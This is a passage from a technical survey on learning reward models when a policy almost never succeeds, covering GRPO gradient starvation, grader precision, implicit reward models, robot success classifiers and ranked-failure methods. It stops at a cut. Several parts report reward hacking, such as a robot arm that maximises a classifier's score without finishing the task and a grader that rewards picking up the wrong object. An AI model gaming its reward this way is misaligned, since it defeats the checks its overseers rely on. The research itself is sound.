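# Learning rewards for tasks the base policy almost never gets right

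## How a reward is learned, and why rare success makes it hard

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model a policy. It may be a robot controller that turns camera images into movements, or a language model that turns a question into an answer. The base policy is the model before this training begins.

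The score, or reward, can come from a checker, a fixed program that decides whether an attempt is correct. Examples include unit tests for code, scripts that compare a final answer with an answer key (a trusted reference answer), and proof assistants, which verify formal proofs line by line. Many tasks have no such program, and the usual substitute is a trained model called a grader. People or programs label attempts as correct (positive examples) or incorrect (negative examples), and the grader learns to predict the labels of new attempts. Graders are also called reward models, success classifiers, verifiers or judges.

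The standard method comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021). Cobbe and colleagues sampled solutions from a language model, labelled each one by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained a second language model to predict the label. At test time, the second model scored 100 solutions per problem, and the highest-scoring one was used as the answer. A model that scores a whole attempt is called an outcome reward model. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training set for such a model as triples of a problem, a candidate solution and a yes-or-no label. A process reward model instead scores each step of the attempt.

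In this recipe, the grader is trained on attempts by the same model it will later grade. This is convenient when the model succeeds fairly often. When the model almost never succeeds, the data contain thousands of failures and a handful of successes, or none. It is then far from clear that the grader will identify a success, or that a policy will learn anything useful from its scores.

### Measuring the policy and the grader

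A policy's success rate on a task is the probability *p* that one attempt is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is. For independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a policy with a 1% success rate has a pass@100 of 63%, and one with a 0.1% success rate has a pass@100 of under 10%. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing *n* = 200 attempts per task, counting the number *c* that passed the unit tests, and computing

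$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible *k*-sized subsets that contain a correct attempt. Even 200 attempts say little about very rare success, though. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 200 fail about 82% of the time and the estimate comes out as zero. "The model never solves this" always means "not in this many tries".

Evaluating a grader requires several measures, because a single accuracy figure hides too much. The true positive rate is the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It depends on the policy as well as on the grader.

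Many graders output a score instead of a verdict. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the grader's stated probability of success and the observed frequency. If a grader assigns 80% to a batch of attempts and 60% of them are correct, the gap for that batch is 20 points. A grader can do well on one measure and still be useless. If the success rate is 1%, a grader that assigns a probability of 1% to every attempt has zero calibration error but an AUC of 0.5.

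### What happens when a whole group fails

Much of the recent training of language models to reason relies on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each task the policy produces a group of *G* attempts, and attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO converts the rewards into relative scores, or advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

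where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

The optimizer then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. (The full method also limits how far the policy moves in one step and penalizes drift from a reference model. Neither changes the argument here.)

If one of eight attempts is correct, and rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so each advantage is exactly zero. The group then supplies no gradient, even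 though it took as much computation as any other.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that if *k* of *G* attempts at a task are correct, the update for that task equals √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* times a direction that contrasts the correct attempts with the incorrect ones. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, and zero when the attempts are all correct or all incorrect.

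If attempts are independent, a group of *G* attempts with success rate *p* fails entirely with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. With 8 attempts, that is 92% at a success rate of 1% and 99.2% at 0.1%. Bay and Yearick used a public collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that in 44% of problems, a group of 8 attempts would either all succeed or all fail, and that 17% would still do so with 64 attempts. The model failed 4.0% of the problems in all 64 attempts. How often a model never succeeds depends heavily on the match between model and problem set. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, counted the training problems for which GRPO never sampled a correct attempt during the entire run. The share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3%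 for Qwen3-4B.

Larger groups help, but they require more attempts. When *p* is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly *G* times *p*, and at a success rate of 0.1% it takes about 693 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success. Another option is to change the formula, since GRPO gets zero signal from a group of all failures because it subtracts the group's own mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a test of a fixed reference instead, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure regardless of the rest of the group. With very small groups, and with 57.5% of tasks showing no success at the start, this version raised accuracy from a base of about 25% to 73.8%, while a method that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation reached about 28%. Larger groups recovered much of the difference. The result also doesn't settle the case where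 success is truly absent, because penalizing eight failures pushes the policy away from those eight attempts, and there are usually a huge number of other ways to fail.

Liao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sampling, since a finite group of attempts can fail to reveal the slope of the expected reward even when it isn't flat. That seems right, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a reason to expect slow learning even with exact gradients. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken over the policy's own attempts and averaged over the training tasks. On a task with success rate *p*, a flawless 0-or-1 grader gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when success is rare. Learning can therefore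 be slow even with a perfectly accurate grader, because nearly all the policy's attempts get the same reward. Including some problems the policy can sometimes solve makes the bound less severe, because they raise the average variance.

A group of samples can include a success and still miss a rare type of correct solution. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) derived the probability that this happens in a group that also contains failures, and so produces an update. Suppose 30% of a policy's attempts at a task succeed, and 1% of its attempts succeed by an unusual method. By their formula, 87% of groups of eight will update the policy without any sample of the unusual method. They also show that such updates can make the unusual method less likely even as the overall success rate rises.

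### Few positives and many false alarms

If rare success starves the policy of gradient, it starves the grader of data too. At a success rate of 0.1%, collecting 500 positive examples takes about 500,000 labelled attempts. With a fast automatic checker that may be tolerable. If a person needs five minutes to judge each attempt, it comes to more than 40,000 hours of work. (How much the ratio of positive to negative examples matters is an empirical question, and experiments on code have measured it.)

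Suppose the grader exists anyway, and that it is decent. The policy makes 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 1%, so 100 are correct and 9,900 are not. The grader has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. It accepts 50 of the correct attempts. It also accepts 495 of the incorrect ones. Precision is 50 out of 545, or 9%, which means that ten of every eleven rewards go to failures. In general,

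$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. To raise precision to 50% in this example, with the true positive rate unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a grader that rejects every attempt is 99% accurate here but useless for finding successes.

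With the same two error rates, about a third of GRPO's groups of eight would contain at least one wrongly accepted attempt, and about 4% would contain a rightly accepted one. The learned grader would therefore leave fewer groups without a training signal, but most of the signals it supplied would be wrong. How much grading errors affect the policy depends on their pattern, and researchers have tested this by deliberately adding errors.

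| Success rate | Groups of 8 that fail entirely | Groups of 64 that fail entirely | Attempts needed for 500 positives | Precision (TPR 50%, FPR 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 53% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 50,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 500,000 | 1% |

A real grader's error rate can be much higher than the 5% in the worked example. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. With a lenient threshold, it accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the incorrect ones. With the strictest threshold they tried, it accepted 62.4% and 18.1%. Precision ranged from 68% to 79%, but the published rates imply that about half of the 750 answers were correct. If the grader kept the same error rates on a policy with a 1% success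 rate, its precision would be about 2% at the lenient threshold and 3% at the strict one.

### Where trustworthy labels come from

How much of this matters in practice depends on what a training team has besides the grader.

In some domains, such as formal proof and competition programming with good tests, a trusted checker exists and the only problem is that successes are rare. These domains don't need a grader to establish what is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a language model with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic, using answer comparison and test cases. DeepSeek-AI didn't use learned graders on these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by triggering the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Success was not rare at the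 start, however, and if accuracy had started near zero, a checker alone would have produced mostly groups in which every attempt failed.

A grader could still help in that case by ranking the failures, so that a nearly correct attempt earns more than a hopeless one. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even a slight difference in score becomes a large difference in advantage. Seven failures scored 0.010 and one scored 0.011 produce the same advantages, −0.38 and +2.65, as seven failures and one real success. This is useful if the grader's ranking is informative, but if the ranking is noise, the policy is trained on that noise as strongly as on a real success. Tao and colleagues used the checker to set the main level of the reward and the reward model only to adjust it within a band, with one band for attempts the checker accepts and another for those it rejects.

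In other cases an answer key exists for the training problems only. The team can easily label as many attempts on those problems as it likes, but the grader has to work on new problems that have no key. Cobbe and colleagues were in this position. Shao, Wang and colleagues were partly in it too, since they derived their grader's labels from answer checking and then used the grader's scores as the reward. They also tried retraining the grader on the policy's newer attempts, mixed with 10% of older data, because a grader fitted to an earlier policy may score the current policy's attempts inaccurately.

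Positive labels from an answer key become less reliable as success gets rarer. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled "correct". A few lucky guesses hardly matter when a policy solves 60% of problems. But if it truly solves 0.1% and guesses the right number another 0.5% of the time, five out of six positive examples are lucky guesses, and a grader trained on them mostly learns to recognize those.

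For advice, essays and most other open-ended requests, the learned grader is the only source of reward. DeepSeek-AI did use reward models for these. Their helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judging which response in each pair was better. They used this preference-based reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps because they had found that using it for longer risked reward hacking. Such tasks are hard because there is no independent measurement of the success rate. Without a checker, a team can see that its grader accepted 545 attempts, but not that only 9% of those were correct.

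### Hard to solve, hard to check

A measured success rate can be low because a task is hard to solve or because its answers are hard to check. A Sudoku grid is harder to fill in than to check. A simple algebra problem may be easy to solve but hard to check with a program, because the correct answer can take many equivalent forms. Tao and colleagues found that one commonly used rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers in their set of 750 answers, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Under that checker, a policy that solved 10% of such problems would appear to solve about 1%. Success may therefore look rare partly because the checker is too strict, which more training will not fix.

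Tests can also accept wrong attempts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with tasks where failing a test reliably shows that an attempt is wrong, but passing every available test does not show that it is right. For example, a timetable that double-books a room is invalid, but one that meets every listed constraint may still have a problem that nobody listed. Negative examples are therefore more trustworthy than positive ones in these tasks. A policy that rarely succeeds has few positive examples, so those it appears to have deserve particular suspicion.

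When success is rare, a learned grader is most promising for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. The grader might learn to check answers well even though the policy rarely produces correct ones.

### Recognizing what the policy cannot produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this idea in about the cleanest form available. They compared two ways of building a grader from a language model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that reads the language model's internal representation of an attempt and returns a score. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

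$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π is the language model after training, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a positive constant. In words, a response scores well if training has made it more probable than it was.

The implicit kind looks like a bad bet when success is rare. To raise the score of correct responses it must make them more likely, so it seems that it has to learn to solve the task in order to grade it. Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that it does not. Say that a grader separates right from wrong with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ above every incorrect one. Their theorem states that an implicit reward model can achieve this even when, on every prompt,

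$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

A model can score every correct response above every incorrect one and still almost never produce a correct one, because the score depends on a ratio of probabilities, while success depends on their absolute size. If we multiply the probability of every correct response by *e*^(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, every correct response scores exactly δ above every incorrect one. When δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a model that succeeded once in a million attempts now succeeds fewer than three times in a million.

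This result shows that such a grader exists, but not whether ordinary training on ordinary data will find it. An experiment addresses that question.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. A proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each point appears once and each consecutive pair is linked, but no general algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP. Razin, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks of ten points each. For each network, they supplied one ordering that forms a Hamiltonian cycle and one that doesn't, and they trained both kinds of grader from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to prefer the valid ordering.

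On the test networks, the implicit reward model ranked the valid ordering higher in 99.3% of pairs, and the explicit one did so in 98.0%. The language model inside the implicit reward model then generated one cycle for every network, training and test, and none was correct. Having no successes in 1,200 attempts suggests an average success rate below roughly 0.25%, though one attempt per network cannot prove that the rate is zero. Other network sizes and training settings gave similar results.

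So a model can learn to recognize successes that it almost never produces. The positive examples, though, came from Razin, Lin and colleagues, who built each network around a known solution. They picked a random ordering of the ten points, added the links that make it a cycle, and then added each remaining possible link with a probability of 20%. Random guessing would rarely have found these solutions, since a random ordering of ten points traces a given cycle about once in 181,000 tries. The experiment therefore shows that a grader can succeed on a task where its policy fails, but it doesn't solve the shortage of positive examples.

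The test was also easier than training would be. It compared one valid ordering with one invalid ordering at a time, so a score of 99.3% means that the invalid one won 0.7% of comparisons. If a policy produced one success among 10,000 failures and the same error rate held, about 70 failures would outrank the success.

A further difficulty is that planted solutions are off-policy data, meaning that something other than the policy in training produced them, and the policy's own eventual successes may look different. Prose leaves much more room for differences of style than orderings of ten numbers do. In a separate experiment on general chat responses, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of grader and then reworded the test responses without changing their meaning. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 68.7% for the explicit reward models and from 64.6% to 57.9% for the implicit ones, where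 chance is 50%. The researchers attribute the implicit models' weaker results to a heavier reliance on the particular words of a response. A grader trained on planted solutions may therefore miss the policy's first real success because it is worded differently.

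## Robots and games: rewards learned from a few successes or from ranked failures

Robotics researchers ran into the shortage of positive examples early, and for many tasks they could easily get around it. A robot that has never put a mug on a coaster can't supply a picture of the result, but a person can set the mug down by hand and photograph it, without knowing how the robot should move its arm. Like the planted Hamiltonian cycles, these pictures are examples of success that the policy didn't produce.

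### Success classifiers and how policies exploit them

A success classifier estimates the probability that a task is finished from the robot's current state, often just a camera image. Its positive training examples are images of the finished task, and its negative examples are states the robot visits while the task is unfinished. During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is usually the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so moving from 1% to 10% raises the reward as much as moving from 10% to 100%. If the estimate climbs smoothly as the mug nears the coaster, the policy gets guidance before it has ever succeeded.

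The weakness is that training pushes the policy toward any state that scores high, even if the task isn't done. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned an odd arm movement that brought the classifier's output to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The classifier had never been trained on negatives of that kind. A classifier's false positive rate on ordinary states is therefore a poor guide to its rate on the states a policy will learn to reach. A fixed set of negatives would prevent this only if it covered everything the robot could possibly do.

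### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, a method that keeps adding negative examples. A person supplies examples of success at the start. The policy then acts for a while, the classifier trains to distinguish the person's examples from the states the policy has just visited, and the policy trains on the updated reward. These three steps repeat. If the policy finds a strange arm position that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that position becomes a negative example in the next round and its score falls.

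The classifier in VICE has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here *s* is a state, *a* is an action, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes that action, and *p* is the learned part. The reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to log *p* − log π. The first term favours states and actions that resemble success, and the second discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

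Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks against a fixed classifier, whose negatives came from a random policy, and against the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. When rewarded for being at the goal at every step, it finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier, 1.61 with the true reward and 0.64 with VICE. VICE also beat the true reward at pushing an object, but not in a small maze. The averages cover only five runs and the spread was wide, especially with the true reward. Still, on two of the tasks the learned reward worked better than a perfectly accurate one, probably because the accurate one gave no signal until the robot happened to reach the goal. VICE needed many positive examples, from 500 for the crawling robot to 10,000 for the pushing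 task.

### Before the first success and after it

VICE labels everything the policy visits as a failure. Those labels are correct while the policy never succeeds, but they can still produce a useless reward. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) gives the example of a robot in a zigzag maze. A neural network classifier can easily separate the visited positions from the goal, and it then assigns them all a probability near zero, so the reward no longer favours any direction. Smoothing the classifier instead gives high scores to positions just across a wall from the goal, and the robot stops there.

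The remedy in that article, a method called MURAL, makes the classifier less certain about places the robot has seldom visited. For each state, it compares how well a classifier could fit the data with that state labelled a success and with it labelled a failure. In the simplest case, where states share no features, a state with *n* visits and no success gets a success probability of 1/(*n* + 2). A new place therefore scores 50% and a place with 98 unsuccessful visits scores 1%, which draws the policy towards unexplored areas. With a neural network, the similarity between states also draws the policy towards the goal.

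Once the policy starts succeeding, some of the negative labels become false. The harm depends on whether the policy's successes look like the person's examples. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and visited states, and a share *q* of the visited states are successes that look exactly like the examples. The best possible classifier gives successes a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) and failures zero. A success scores 0.999 when *q* is 0.1%, and still scores 0.67 when *q* is 50%. The false labels therefore do little damage, because successes still rank above failures.

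But if the person's photographs have slightly different lighting, or never show the gripper, the classifier can lower its training loss by learning that difference, and a real success by the policy may score no better than a failure. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this effect in a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used a related method, in which the grader learns to tell full demonstrations from the policy's attempts. The ordinary form of this method solved none of four levels. When they used the true reward only to remove successful attempts from the negatives, the policy needed at least ten times fewer attempts.

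That test requires a checker, and it can detect the problem but not fix it. For cases without a checker, Żołna and colleagues paired successful demonstrations with the wrong instructions to create negative examples. For instance, a walk to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure for "pick up a box". These negatives stay valid however good the policy becomes. With them and a second grader that discouraged the policy from exploiting the first, the policy approached a 100% success rate.

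*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) instead treats the policy's attempts as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportions. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) gives the resulting loss for a grader *R* that outputs a probability of success:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[-\log(1-R)]$$

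The subscript + means an average over known successes, *U* means an average over unlabelled attempts, and η is the share of successes among the unlabelled attempts. The second term treats every unlabelled attempt as a failure, and the third subtracts the expected contribution of the hidden successes. Without a checker, nobody knows η, so it has to be chosen. *Offline Learning* sets it to 0.5. If the real share is 0.1%, this subtracts far too much, and minimising the loss then pushes the scores of known successes towards certainty without limit.

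### Three tasks on a real robot

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of positive examples to 80 images of success per task, few enough for a person to photograph in one sitting. In the three tasks, a robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without creasing it, and slide a book into any free slot on a shelf. The policy took only camera images as input and learned from scratch.

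The new step was to ask a person a few questions. At fixed intervals, the system asked whether the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question showed a success. It asked 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, out of thousands of recorded states. Asking about high-scoring states makes sense because nearly all the others are obvious failures, so labels for them would add little. Also, a false alarm misleads the policy only if its score is high.

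| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from ten trials, so even a perfect result could come from a true rate of about 75%. The difference from the fixed classifier is still large. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours.

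The questions also partly solved the off-policy problem. Each "yes" added one of the policy's own successes to the positive examples, alongside the staged photographs. VICE still labelled that state as a negative too, as it does every visited state, but the positive label would easily outweigh the negative one. If training draws equally from about 100 positives and 19,000 visited states, the confirmed success comes up as a positive 190 times as often as a negative.

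In simulation, Singh and colleagues started from only ten images per task. For opening a cabinet door, the combined method reached nearly 100% success in all five runs, while training with a correct reward given only for success failed in nearly all of them. As in the crawling experiment, a rough grader worked better for training than an exact checker when success was rare. But these tasks are unusually favourable because a person can stage the finished state, one image is enough to recognize it, and a state that looks closer to the goal usually is closer.

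Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, relied less on visual closeness. Their classifier *C* estimates whether an action will lead to success later, not whether the task is finished now. They weight its training so that *C*/(1 − *C*) equals the probability of future success, which obeys the following rule:

$$P(\text{future success} \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\text{success now} \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{future success} \mid s',a')\big]$$

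The primes mark the next state and action, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts distant events. The examples of success determine the first term, and the classifier's prediction one step later determines the second, so credit passes backwards along moves the robot has made. This approach beat earlier methods that learn a separate reward, but it needs some recorded path towards the goal. If the robot has never come near a success, there is little credit to pass back, and the method depends on how well the network generalizes.

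Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that all of these methods rely on an unstated assumption. It is impossible to tell from a set of successes alone how often each state in it counts as a success, because that depends on how often the person visited the state and failed. The usual solution is to assume that the person visits each state about as often as the robot does. This is plainly false when the robot almost never succeeds and the person easily does. Their method often worked anyway, and they also derived a version designed for the worst case.

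### Learning from ranked failures

Some tasks have no finished state to photograph, and sometimes nobody can perform the task well. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that poor attempts can be enough if somebody ranks them. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward *r*(*s*) for each state such that a better attempt gets a higher total. If τᵢ ≺ τⱼ means that attempt *j* is better than attempt *i*, the loss is:

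$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that attempt *j* is the better one. If its total is 2 and the other attempt's is 1, the probability is 73%, and training pushes the totals further apart. The loss does not require the best attempt to be good. A policy can therefore collect a higher total than any attempt in the training data, for example by spending all its time in the kind of state the best attempt reached only briefly.

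Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took twelve attempts by an agent during its training, ranked them by true score, and hid the score display from the grader. They compared short clips from different attempts, which produced thousands of training pairs. The table gives the best average from three training runs.

| Game | Best attempt in the training data | Policy trained on the learned reward |
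|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The policy beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games. In Space Invaders, the grader gave its highest score to a frame with every alien destroyed, which none of the twelve attempts had achieved. This comes close to showing directly that a grader can recognize a success it has never seen. However, the score for that frame depended mostly on the player's protective barriers, which were still intact, so it isn't quite clear what the grader recognized.

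Results on walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator were more mixed. A one-legged hopper, whose early attempts covered at most 3.7 units of distance, learned to cover 15.1, close to the 15.9 it reached with the true reward. A two-legged runner improved from 12.5 to 46.9, but it reached 199 with the true reward. Its early attempts had mostly been crawling, and the policy learned to crawl faster. A four-legged robot got worse, covering 7.3 units compared with 54.6 in its best early attempt.

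T-REX didn't need perfect rankings. In the hopper task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. With rankings from paid online workers, it beat the best attempt in five of the eight Atari games. In Enduro, however, the workers ordered only 59% of pairs correctly, and the policy scored almost nothing.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to do the ranking. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate a few unranked demonstrations, then makes it choose random actions some of the time. It ranks the resulting attempts higher when they contain less randomness. This adds the assumption that the imitating policy is clearly better than chance and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. The assumption held in the paper's tests, and the final policy beat the best demonstration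 in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the policy averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

### When "less bad" points towards success

Both methods rely on the idea that whatever separates bad attempts from worse ones will also separate good attempts from bad ones. For this to work, the attempts must differ in quality to begin with. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent scored zero for its first 3,000 training steps, so Brown and colleagues took their attempts from step 3,100 onwards. Before that, the score gave them nothing to rank. A task with an all-or-nothing result is like those first 3,000 steps unless somebody can judge which failures came closer. D-REX doesn't help here, because adding noise to a policy that always fails can't make it fail any more often. It would still produce a ranking, but the ranking might have nothing to do with success. (Learning from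 failures with no ranking at all is a separate problem, which researchers have studied in generative models.)

The signs of quality must also remain valid as the policy improves. In Breakout, having fewer bricks left is better for both beginners and experts. In Pong, the grader learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, which are better than quick losses but aren't wins. T-REX did worst in games where the player has to navigate a maze while balancing several aims. It scored zero in Hero. It also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from human beginners, the best of whom scored 2,600 points.

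Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the average demonstration, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible performance and the demonstrations' average. On the right, ε_Φ measures how much the features the learned policy encounters differ from those of an ideal policy, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. Poor demonstrations leave more room for improvement, which makes the condition easier to meet if the reward stays accurate. That accuracy is a demanding requirement because, with γ at 0.99, the fraction multiplies the largest error by 200, and even a reward that ranks the demonstrations correctly may have that error in a state that none of them came near.

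The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a policy can do well with a poor learned reward. The T-REX reward for Q*bert tracked the true score badly outside the training data, yet the policy scored 40 times as high as the best attempt after it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward tracks the true score.

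### General robot reward models in 2025 and 2026

The classifiers of 2018 and 2019 each worked for one task. More recent work trains general reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and can score tasks they weren't trained on. Most start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. A weak policy produces mostly failures, but the data for training these models contain huge numbers of successes, recorded by people operating robots by remote control, and few failures, because research groups tend to discard them.

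Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models on videos of real robots that people had scored. The models' rankings of pairs of attempts matched people's 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, where chance is 50%. The models gave too much credit for apparent progress. When a robot poured nuts and spilled some beside the plate, two of the three kept raising the reward. Tian and colleagues blame the lack of real failures in the training data. One of the three, ReWiND (2025), makes artificial failures by altering successful recordings, which they argue don't resemble the mistakes robots make.

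*RoboReward* (2026) also creates failures from successes, by cutting videos short and attaching the wrong instruction, much as Żołna and colleagues did in their grid world. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added real failures. Their data set has more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. For a successful recording, the model learns to predict how far along the task is at each frame. Progress is hard to quantify in a failure, so the model only has to learn that the failure is worse than a success at the same task, the kind of comparison T-REX uses.

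To see what each part contributed, Liang and colleagues trained versions without it and tested them on 976 new recordings:

| Training | Correlation of score with elapsed time in successful videos | Ranking score | Average score gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successes only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With real failures added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

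The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a score of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The first column barely changes, so a team that checked its grader only on successful videos would have seen almost no benefit from failures.

The improvement carried over to training. With Robometer as the reward, a real robot's success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the RoboReward model. On a two-stage task it rose from 20% to 70%, while with RoboReward it stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Tests on recorded videos can miss this kind of exploitation, so the lack of any test in policy training is a real gap in *RoboJev* (2026),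 a success detector openly released in October.

A policy that succeeds 20% of the time is not a hard case, though, since 83% of groups of eight attempts would include a success. Liang and colleagues came closer to the hard case in simulation, where they trained policies from scratch on two tasks that the grader had not seen. Policies trained with Robometer learned two to four times as efficiently as policies rewarded only for success. But they chose those two tasks because policies rewarded only for success eventually reached nearly 100% on them. The result therefore doesn't show whether Robometer helps on tasks that a policy can't learn without it.

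## Arithmetic and code tasks with planted grading errors

On a real robot, researchers cannot count every reward that a learned grader gives by mistake. When a task has an exact checker, they can corrupt its grades on purpose, so they know the rate and pattern of the errors. They can still use the uncorrupted grades to measure what the policy has learned.

### Random errors and the direction of learning

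The simplest error to plant is a random one whose probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how GRPO behaves when the grader accepts each correct attempt with one fixed probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and each incorrect attempt with another, the false positive rate (FPR).

The average reward is then TPR for a correct attempt and FPR for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation σ. In a large group, the gap between their average advantages is therefore

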